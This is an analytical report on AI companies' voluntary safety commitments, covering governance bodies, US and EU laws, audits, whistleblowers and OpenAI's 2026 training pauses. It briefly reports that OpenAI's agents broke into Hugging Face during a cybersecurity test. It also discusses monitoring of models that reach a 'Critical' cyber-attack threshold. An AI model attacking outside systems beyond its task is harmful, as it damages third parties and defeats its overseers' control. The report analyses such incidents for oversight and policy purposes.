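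Under the terms of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, the Safety and Security Committee of its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states and had to be satisfied that the nonprofit wasn't giving away its mission. The Foundation also appoints and can remove the directors of the new for-profit company. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders.

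The committee can still halt a release if OpenAI loosens its safety framework. But it isn't required to, so it would provide no protection if its members preferred to let a launch go ahead. The Foundation's board chooses those members, and most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and the terms required that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors not sit on it either.

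| Body | What it can stop | Who chooses its members | Use of its power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | Any decision, by dismissing the chief executive | The board itself | Dismissed Altman, who was back within days |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk reports that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals; other decisions only through the directors it elects | The trustees themselves | Has elected directors; no well-known case of blocking a decision |
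| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, since 2025 | The release of any model | The OpenAI Foundation's board | No well-known case of ordering a halt |

The lack of known vetoes is hard to interpret. Management may drop plans because it expects the body to refuse them, as in the 1992 model of the central banker, or the body may never object. Publishing the body's advice on each amendment would help outsiders tell which is true. Giving the Trust a veto over amendments that weaken the promise would be a modest step from its present right to be consulted, and version 3.2 has already given it a veto over the choice of outside reviewers.

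### Whether a company can lock itself in

A company's board can replace its policies. To make a promise harder to undo, the company could put it in its charter, give control of it to a trust, or sign a contract with an outsider.

In Delaware, where both Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, a charter is the hardest of these to change, because the board must propose an amendment and shareholders must then approve it. At Anthropic, a single share held by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the general vote, so they can give shareholder approval by themselves. If the charter required a two-thirds majority, they would need about a third of the remaining votes, some of which they could supply from their ordinary shares, about 240 million each. Requiring the Trust to agree in a separate vote would bind them much more tightly.

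The founders' share protects Anthropic's promises from its new investors, but it doesn't make the founders keep a costly one. The prospectus warned holders of ordinary shares that they generally couldn't affect the outcome of any vote. A fund that thought the November delay was a waste of money could sell its shares, but it couldn't replace the directors. Lichtenberg reports that if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

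Anthropic's legal form works similarly. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* says this gives the board "legal latitude" to do so, which would help directors defend either a delay or a launch if shareholders sued. The law protects an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it, unless no sensible person could have approved it.

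In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, so members of the public, who would bear most of the harm, can't. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must together own 2% of the shares or $2m worth, whichever is less. At the closing price on 20 November, $2m would buy about 22,500 Anthropic shares, so a small fund that cared about safety could bring a case. To win, it would have to show that the directors had failed to weigh the public purpose at all, or had weighed it in a way the law doesn't protect. Proof that they had changed a voluntary policy would probably not be enough.

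A trust can keep a power out of its creators' hands if its terms don't let them take that power back. Anthropic said in 2023 that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change its Trust without the trustees' consent, explaining that the arrangement was experimental. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust under the new structure. Employees are the group most likely to resist a broken safety promise, so requiring their support is a real protection, but the November 2023 revolt at OpenAI shows that they can also side with the chief executive. loops found nothing in the pre-listing charter that let shareholders override the Trust, and noted that the agreement governing the Trust wasn't public. Outsiders therefore couldn't work out what it would take to dismantle the Trust.

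A contract needs someone to hold the company to it. In February 2024, a Delaware judge struck down much of an agreement that gave the founder of the investment bank Moelis a veto over most of what its board did, ruling that such restrictions belonged in the charter. The state's legislature then changed the law to let companies make such agreements with shareholders. In principle, an AI company could now sell a few shares to an independent safety organisation and promise not to weaken its safety policy without that organisation's consent. But the two could agree to cancel the contract, which is Schelling's problem of the third party who accepts payment to release someone from a promise. If the company broke the contract, a court might award money instead of stopping the launch, and the organisation would struggle to show what it had lost.

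The attorneys general are harder to buy off. They enforce OpenAI's terms on behalf of the public, and OpenAI's shareholders alone can't release the company from those terms. But the attorneys general can still agree to changes, and voters can replace them with people who care less about AI safety. Their power also depends on OpenAI having started as a charity. Anthropic never had a nonprofit parent, so giving a public official the same power over it would require a new law or a voluntary agreement.

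Making a commitment harder to change also makes its mistakes last longer. If Anthropic had put its first policy in its charter, it would have needed a shareholder vote to lengthen the three-month testing interval. A charter is better suited to the rule for amending the policy, which could require a six-month delay and the Trust's consent for any change that lets a model launch sooner. The thresholds and safeguards could then stay in the policy, where the company can correct them.

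## Adding legal penalties and outside checks

A company that can rewrite its own promise may still keep it if the law punishes a breach. A legal penalty raises F, the fine in the keep-or-break condition, and an official finding against the company probably raises R, the lost trust. The law can also make a breach more likely to be noticed. But American lawmakers have mostly let AI companies write the safety rules they are legally required to follow.

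### Laws that make a company follow its own framework

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500m a year. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so a company that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. Catastrophic risks here are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident.

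The company still decides what its framework requires. It must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the security of its models. The statute doesn't set the thresholds or require a company to delay anything when it reaches one.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1m per violation. In the earlier example, a ten-week delay cost the company $400m, or $40m a week, so the maximum fine for one violation equals the cost of about four hours of delay. Amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10m, according to the California Legislature's analysis. A $10m fine would have equalled the cost of less than two days of delay. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company launched ten weeks too early and a court counted each day as a separate violation, the fines could reach $70m, which is still much less than $400m.

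The company can also loosen its framework before a launch. It has 30 days to publish a change, so under a literal reading it might even be able to rewrite the text, launch the same day and publish the new version four weeks later. The attorney general could reply that a published framework stays in force until the company publishes a new one.

A company could use the same statute to bind itself. Since it must comply with its whole framework, it could include a rule that any weakening of the framework, including of this rule, takes effect only after six months. Launching under looser terms before then would be a violation. The fine would be small, but the attorney general would have a clear case.

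A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, which leaves a little less room for vagueness. The maximum fine is $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the earlier maximums as $10m and $30m.

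The most promising difference is a new developer-funded office within New York's financial regulator. The office can write rules to implement the law and consider requiring more reporting. Staff whose job is to read frameworks are more likely to spot a breach than an attorney general who handles legal work for the whole state.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI companies, and the EU treats a company's safety framework as a way of meeting them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes how, though its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. According to A&O Shearman's summary, a company that signs the code agrees to write a safety framework, follow it, update it and notify the EU's AI Office of it.

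Companies don't have to sign the Code of Practice and may show in other ways that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code isn't legally binding, and following it doesn't create a presumption of compliance (DLA Piper, 2025). The European Commission therefore punishes breaches of the Act rather than of the Code, though a signatory that ignored its own framework would presumably struggle to show that it had met its duties under the Act.

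Fines are much larger in the EU than in the US. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reports that this power took effect on 2 August 2026, along with powers to demand evaluations of a model and restrict its sale.

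For a company with a turnover of $20bn, the maximum fine would be $600m. In the earlier example, a company with a 50% chance of detection expected to lose $250.5m by breaking its promise, so it launched. With a $600m fine instead of a $1m one, it would expect to lose $550m, so it would wait.

European law also makes rewriting the promise less attractive, because a company can loosen its framework only as far as the Act allows. Rewriting cost the company $100m in bad press and resignations. If the Commission might also find the new text inadequate and impose the full $600m fine, rewriting is cheaper than a $400m delay only if the chance of the fine is below 50%.

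It isn't clear yet how strict this minimum will be. In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This standard protects the public against one careless company, but it may offer less protection if all the leading companies relax their precautions together, since their practices partly determine what counts as the state of the art.

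### False claims to customers and investors

A company that advertises its safety practices also has to obey older laws against misleading people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It gets an order, and can then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5bn for violating the resulting order. States have their own consumer laws, and California's allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, the penalties for misleading 160,000 customers could reach $400m.

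Under securities law, the Securities and Exchange Commission and investors who lost money can sue over false or misleading statements that matter to investors. If the false statement is in the documents for a public share offering, investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and they can recover up to the offering price. Anthropic raised $81bn in its November offering. If exposure of a false safety statement pushed the shares 1% below the offering price, buyers could claim about $810m, twice the cost of the delay.

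These laws apply less well to broken safety promises than one might expect from the sums involved. A company that meant to wait when it published its policy did not lie, even if it later changes its mind. Laws against lying therefore don't cover the main case self-binding is meant to address.

They work better on statements of fact. Anthropic's contractors used its models without weapons filters for eleven months, so a claim during that time that the filters covered every user would have been false, whatever the company intended. SB 53 similarly bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

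Customers may also not care about a company's safety promises. Someone who pays for help with spreadsheets probably didn't choose the product for its policy on stolen model weights, so a false statement about that policy might not count as deceiving them. Investors care more, but a company can protect itself by warning them in its prospectus that its safety policy may change, which makes the promise less useful as a commitment.

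| Law | What counts as a breach | Who can act | Maximum penalty | In force | Can the company weaken its text first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Not following its framework; missing documents or incident reports; false safety statements | Attorney general | $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 | Yes, with reasons published within 30 days |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | Attorney general | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 1 January 2027 | Yes, on the same terms |
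| EU AI Act | Failing the Act's duties, intentionally or negligently | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Only as far as the Act allows |
| US consumer law | Misleading customers about something that matters to them | FTC; states under their own laws | Over $50,000 per violation of an FTC order; state penalties vary | Since 1938 at federal level | Yes, for future conduct |
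| US securities law | Misleading investors about something that matters to them | Securities and Exchange Commission; investors | For a false offering document, up to the offering price in investors' claims | Since 1933 | Yes, if it doesn't mislead them about the change |

### Enforcement up to December 2026

In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

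A subpoena is a demand for information, not an accusation. The FTC could use the documents to compare what the companies told customers with what they did, and their promises would then become central. But it can also call a practice unfair, even if the company made no promise about it, when the practice causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

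California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. This mainly accuses OpenAI of carelessness, and the state could make the same accusation against a company that had never published a framework. The reported core of California's case therefore doesn't depend on a claim that a company broke its word, and the subpoenas don't yet amount to one.

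A company's promises can still matter in a negligence case. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by what similar companies do. If most developers filter requests about weapons, a victim's lawyer can ask why the defendant didn't, even if it never promised to. Rewriting its own policy won't help a company much while its rivals keep theirs.

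The main weakness of negligence law is that somebody usually has to be harmed before anyone can sue. It also does least to deter the worst disasters, because a company worth $500bn can't pay for $2tn of damage.

### Why a penalty can produce a weaker promise

If the law punishes a company for breaking its own rules, the company can reduce its risk of punishment by writing weaker ones. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in late December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, and kept it separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy, which then still contained the commitment to pause, stayed voluntary.

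Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. On this reading, the law enforces the vague promises in this framework but not the detailed ones in Anthropic's other document. An auditor would probably find that the company had followed the framework, because its promises were easy to keep.

Anthropic explained that the voluntary policy should describe what it believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. This is reasonable, because the company revises its policy often, and legal review of each version would slow down improvements as well as retreats. But the separation means that the attorney general probably can't fine Anthropic for breaking the stricter document.

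The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which could also describe the voluntary policy. Its ban on false statements covers everything a company publishes about how it manages those risks, so Anthropic could break the law by falsely claiming to have followed its voluntary policy.

Using the voluntary policy as the legal framework wouldn't have prevented the February rewrite. Anthropic would only have had to publish its reasons, which it did anyway.

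A larger fine can make the problem worse. Suppose that publishing a strict framework would bring a company $100m worth of trust, but there is a 30% chance that it will reach the threshold with its filters unfinished. It would then have to either wait, at a cost of $400m, or launch in breach of the framework, with a 50% chance that outsiders notice. With a $1m fine, launching would cost $250.5m on average, so the company would launch. The expected cost of publishing the strict framework is therefore 30% of $250.5m, or about $75m. This is less than the $100m benefit, so the company publishes it. With a $600m fine, the company would wait instead. The expected cost rises to 30% of $400m, or $120m, which exceeds the benefit, so the company publishes something vague.

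The public hasn't lost a precaution in this example, because the company was going to break the strict promise. The more worrying case is a company that means to keep its promises but sometimes makes mistakes. If its framework contains 50 specific commitments, and it has a 2% chance of missing each one in a given year, it will miss one a year on average. It could tolerate a $1m fine. If each mistake might cost $600m, its lawyers would tell it to delete most of the commitments, including many it would have kept. All three state laws make fines depend on how serious the violation was, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

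One reply is to set minimum content for safety frameworks by law, so that a company can't escape by writing less. Gallagher cites Dean Ball's opposing view that it is arguably a strength of SB 53 that it doesn't prescribe standards, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to choose the best ones. This is a good argument against putting a particular jailbreak test into a statute, but a much weaker one against rules about form. A law could require every framework to state, for each threshold, which safeguard must be in place and what the company will do if it isn't ready. Legislators wouldn't have to choose the threshold or the safeguard, and a framework that named neither would be illegal.

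Another reply is to have someone else write the standards. Gallagher's model is American accounting, where an independent nonprofit board writes the rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Listed companies pay for the board through a compulsory fee, so none of them can punish it by withdrawing money. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI. The government would choose the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Competition might produce better methods, but companies would look for the most lenient body, so the government would have to check the results closely.

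AI is harder to standardise than accounting. Accountants disagree about how to value things but have long experience of counting them, while there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might deceive its developer. An independent body could begin with what people already know how to test, such as resistance to jailbreaks and control of access to weights.

### Checks that make a breach easier to notice

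#### Employees

The employees who run the safeguards are likely to know about a breach first. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting concerns to the authorities or to managers who can act on them. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the statute. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform directors every quarter.

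If an employee shows that reporting contributed to an action against them, such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken that action anyway. The court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

Suppose 20 employees know about a breach, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report rises to 88%. With the earlier figures of $500m in lost trust and a $1m fine, the average cost of a breach rises from about $321m to $440m, so the company waits. Real employees talk to each other, so their decisions aren't independent, but a small change in each person's willingness to report can matter more than the fine.

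The whistleblower protection has gaps. Lawmakers dropped contractors from it, though contractors were the people using Anthropic's models without filters. The law protects safety staff who report a breach of the company's compliance framework, because such a breach violates the statute. If the company breaks only its separate voluntary policy, they have to show a specific and substantial danger or rely on other whistleblower laws. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final law left out whistleblower protection altogether.

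#### Reviewers and embedded evaluators

The only outside reviews Anthropic's policy requires are a yearly check on its procedures and reviews of some redacted risk reports. According to GovAI, Anthropic explains that no well-established organisations exist to review more widely. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them, which would show demand.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei (2026) proposed them in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to having them whatever its rivals did. By the end of November, it had begun working with some. Depending on the terms, embedded evaluators can read messages, question staff and see models before launch. They therefore have a good chance of noticing a doubtful finding that a model is just below a threshold, which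 someone reading only the published report would probably miss.

What outside reviewers notice is only useful if they can tell someone. At Anthropic, METR couldn't publish most of its best evidence. Giving reviewers the right to share everything with a regulator would largely solve this without revealing secrets to competitors.

Who pays for outside checks also matters. METR has said that it relies on donations and doesn't take money from AI companies, though it does use free access to their models. This funding keeps it independent but may not pay for permanent staff at every developer. Bank regulators often charge the banks they inspect, under rules that stop a bank from choosing its inspector.

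#### Annual audits

An August 2025 version of SB 53 included independent audits, as an analysis published by Stanford Law School (2025) shows, but the final law doesn't. Illinois became the first state to require such audits when its governor signed a similar law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the law passed despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. The audits begin in 2028, which gives people time to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

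The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to show its auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises without taking notes. The audit also covers internal controls, including how they apply to contractors, so an auditor might have caught the missing filters.

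The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious bribes, but an auditor who charges $5m a year and hopes to keep the client for ten years still has $50m in fees at stake. The Decoder reports that under Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, evaluators would be rated and assigned to companies to prevent "evaluator shopping". Illinois could adopt that idea without changing much else in its law.

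The auditor reports on whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework, but doesn't have to say whether the framework is any good. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Because audits happen once a year, they could reveal an improper launch long after the company had earned money from it. A company that refused an audit would face a fine of up to $1m the first time and up to $3m after that, though an open refusal would attract more attention than most breaches.

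| Check | What it can see | Who pays | Who chooses the checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever their jobs show them | The company runs the internal channel | Nobody; employees decide whether to report |
| Anthropic's outside reviews | Its procedures every year; some redacted risk reports | Anthropic pays for the yearly check | Anthropic, with the Trust approving reviewers of risk reports |
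| Embedded evaluators | Roughly what an employee can see | No fixed rule; donors fund METR | The company, so far |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | The company, whatever the result | The company |

### Amodei's outline for legislation

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an essay outlining laws that would go much further. The outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. Parekh (2026) describes most of the details in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay.

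Companies would assess each frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and its developers can lose control of it. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The government could block training runs as well as releases, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners work inside banks.

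For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. To control the overall pace, he suggests letting an agency block models that reach a capability threshold without safeguards to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer.

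This is an if-then commitment in which the company no longer makes the decision. Rivals would face the same threshold, and a company couldn't avoid it by rewriting its own policy. Parekh thinks the result would be close to a licence to train. It would also make the agency's mistakes much more damaging, since one badly chosen threshold could stop every American developer at once.

Anthropic's June proposal addresses the problem of small fines by tying penalties to a company's global revenue and raising them for repeated violations (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also calls for regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator per developer. These positions partly answer GovAI's complaint in the spring that a company that blamed collective action problems for its weaker promises should lobby harder for regulation.

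Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. Axios quoted Trump's adviser David Sacks calling it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had made a different objection to the September essay. Karpf wants regulation but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down and was preparing to sell shares.

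Rules can protect a leading company from smaller competitors. A compliance cost of $20m a year is 4% of revenue for a company earning $500m and 0.1% for one earning $20bn. A leading company could also favour thresholds that its own safeguards already satisfy. The three state laws reduce the burden on smaller companies by exempting developers with revenue below $500m from their main duties, though a company just above that cutoff would still bear a relatively high cost.

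Parts of the outline would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals. A waiting period does the most harm to the company whose models contribute most to its research, and Anthropic said in November that it had met its own threshold for automated research. Parekh also reports that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted only protection from competitors and courts would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. But Karpf's objection still applies to the choice of thresholds. A company that helps write the technical details could gain a lot there without outsiders noticing. An agency with its own experts could better resist that than one that borrowed them from the developers.

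Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. The bill would still need President Trump's signature. Until such a law passes, Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days remains voluntary.

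## Judging whether a promise changed what a company did

Anthropic has so far only promised its 14-day wait, but AI companies took several costly precautions in 2026. One was a two-week pause in training, which OpenAI cited as evidence that it was "pacing model development", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Before crediting a promise for a precaution like this, an outsider needs to know whether the company had promised to take it and whether the promise contributed to the decision.

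### Four questions

1. Was the promise specific enough to fail?
2. Did the condition occur?
3. Did the company take the precaution?
4. Would it have taken the precaution anyway?

A promise is specific enough to test if someone can say in advance what would break it. xAI's limit on how often its models lie met this standard, so a critic could accuse the company of a breach by citing a single published score. A promise to use "appropriate" safeguards doesn't meet it, because the company can call whatever it does appropriate.

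The condition matters because many if-then commitments have never been triggered. A company that hasn't reached its threshold hasn't broken its commitment, but that doesn't show what it will do when waiting would hurt its business. If the condition has occurred, the outsider should compare what the company did with the exact wording, because pausing some work on a model is different from halting its development.

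The first three answers show whether the company kept its promise, and the last shows whether the promise changed what the company did. A company can keep a promise to do something it would have done anyway. The last question is worth asking even after a breach, because the promise may already have led the company to hire a security team it wouldn't otherwise have hired.

### Evidence about what would have happened anyway

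Nobody can observe what a company would have done if it had not made its promise. Suppose that of every 100 companies that promise a delay, 70 go through with it, and 40 would have delayed even without promising. If promising never makes a company less careful, the promise caused 30 of the 70 delays, or 43%. Crediting it with all 70 would more than double its effect.

Internal documents are the best evidence. If a launch plan written before the danger test gives one date, and a later plan postpones it and cites the threshold, there is little doubt that the promise delayed the launch. Outsiders rarely see such plans, though embedded evaluators might, and a lawsuit can force a company to produce them. Testimony is weaker but easier to get. For example, Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its ASL-3 filters so robust without something like its policy, which is useful evidence even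 though he works there.

Timing can help identify why a company paused if the possible causes happened far apart. A pause that starts two days after a model crosses a threshold, and a year after the company's last accident, is probably more a response to the threshold than to the accident. Timing helps less when the accident and the crossing happen within the same two weeks.

A company would probably have taken a precaution that costs nothing even without the promise. An expensive precaution is less likely to be part of the company's normal routine, but companies also spend heavily because they are frightened or expect a lawsuit.

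Comparing companies that made a promise with companies that didn't can exaggerate the promise's effect, because careful companies are more likely to make promises in the first place. Suppose 80% of companies with a promise take a precaution and 45% of the others do, a gap of 35 points. If the figures before anyone promised were 60% and 35%, the first group improved by 20 points and the second by 10, which leaves only 10 points to attribute to the promise.

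Even that could be too low if companies copy each other. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, Anthropic's promises also improve the companies a researcher would compare it with. There are also only about a dozen leading developers, which is too few for reliable percentages.

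### The White House commitments

The main study of compliance concerns eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more companies did so that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments cover testing, sharing information, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, labelling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI on major social problems.

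Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One is whether the company gives access to model weights only to staff who need it. They scored 16 companies on each indicator, giving a 1 if the company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 if not.

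The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, took the top six places with at least 60% each. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points.

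These scores are mostly evidence on the third question, and only as far as public documents allow. A company gets a 0 if it guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how, and could get a 1 for publishing a good policy that it ignores. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Companies also have good security reasons not to describe their defences. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate of how many companies protect their weights, though it shows how few give the public any way to check.

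The study left out leaks and press reports so that companies would control the evidence used to score them. This is fair to the companies, but it excludes some of the most informative evidence. For example, Fortune reported that OpenAI's safety team never came close to receiving the computing power it was promised, but that report couldn't have lowered OpenAI's score.

A score of 0 doesn't always mean a company broke its promise, either. The July 2023 commitments applied to models more powerful than any in the industry at the time, and the September ones to models more powerful than the company's own best. A company that had trained nothing stronger may have had very little to do. Wang and colleagues also note that some signatories largely don't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights doesn't suit them well. Some commitments are also worded in ways that make them hard to break,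 such as one to support research on "society's greatest challenges".

The study wasn't designed to answer the last question. It has no scores from before the commitments or for companies that never signed. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, perhaps because they had more time to act (Apple had only five months). But the White House approached the leading developers first, and they may already have been doing much of what they promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment, perhaps six months after making it, and explain what they did that they wouldn't have done otherwise.

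Companies' progress reports seldom do this. Before the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) published an update on the promises it had made at earlier summits. Its section on managing frontier risk opens with the Preparedness Framework of December 2023. The Seoul commitments came five months later, so they can't have produced that framework, although they may have influenced later versions. The update also covers commitments from the Bletchley summit, which took place a month before the framework and might have had some effect on it. If companies dated every item, readers could at least discard those that predate the promise.

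### OpenAI's summer pauses

The table applies the four questions to the main precautions of 2026, with the last column giving the most likely reason for each act.

| Act | Specific prior promise? | Condition met? | Did the company do what it had promised? | Most likely trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI pauses some training and holds back Astra, July to August | Partly | Yes | Partly | A security incident, then a threshold |
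| Anthropic pauses some training and tests, summer | No | – | – | Security incidents |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | A security incident |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No public pass mark | Yes, by its own account | Yes | Its own alignment tests |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, November | No | – | – | Its leaders' judgement |
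| Anthropic pauses the general release of new models, autumn | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Its own tests of its filters |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for research | Mostly | Not publicly known | Too early to say | Too early to say |

OpenAI's August decisions are the best candidate for a case where a promise worked. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says a model reaches the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised that if a model reached this threshold, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level.

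On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out this level for an upcoming model, Astra. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required the slowdown. No regulator seems to have ordered it, since a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release.

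But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. It said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

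The dates suggest that the break-in mattered more for the two-week pause. On 18 August, OpenAI described the pause as finished, so it must have begun by about 4 August, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Early test results might have worried staff sooner, but *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) places the pause after the Hugging Face incident and describes its purpose as hardening the systems used for training.

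The range of models each safeguard covered also helps separate the causes. OpenAI required its new monitoring for reinforcement learning and tool-based tests on every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had reached only the lower "High" threshold, so the Critical threshold can't explain that requirement. After 7 August, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and this step does follow the threshold closely. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the models being monitored, and reported that the safeguards brought great cost and delays to its research.

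Whether OpenAI did everything it had promised depends on how one reads "halt further development". The company didn't stop all work on Astra. Some training and tests continued because they already met the new requirements, and smaller training runs went ahead under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that the promised halt lasted only until it had specified suitable standards, and that it was already listing new controls on 7 August. A stricter reader could object that it was still defining some of the requirements over the following weeks. The framework is specific about the danger but doesn't say how anyone outside the company would know when the standards were complete and the halt could end.

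OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra had definitely reached the Critical level. By then it judged its safeguards good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company also planned to rewrite the framework. But OpenAI first accepted some delay under the old text. A company that only wanted to escape the promise would have rewritten it before testing Astra.

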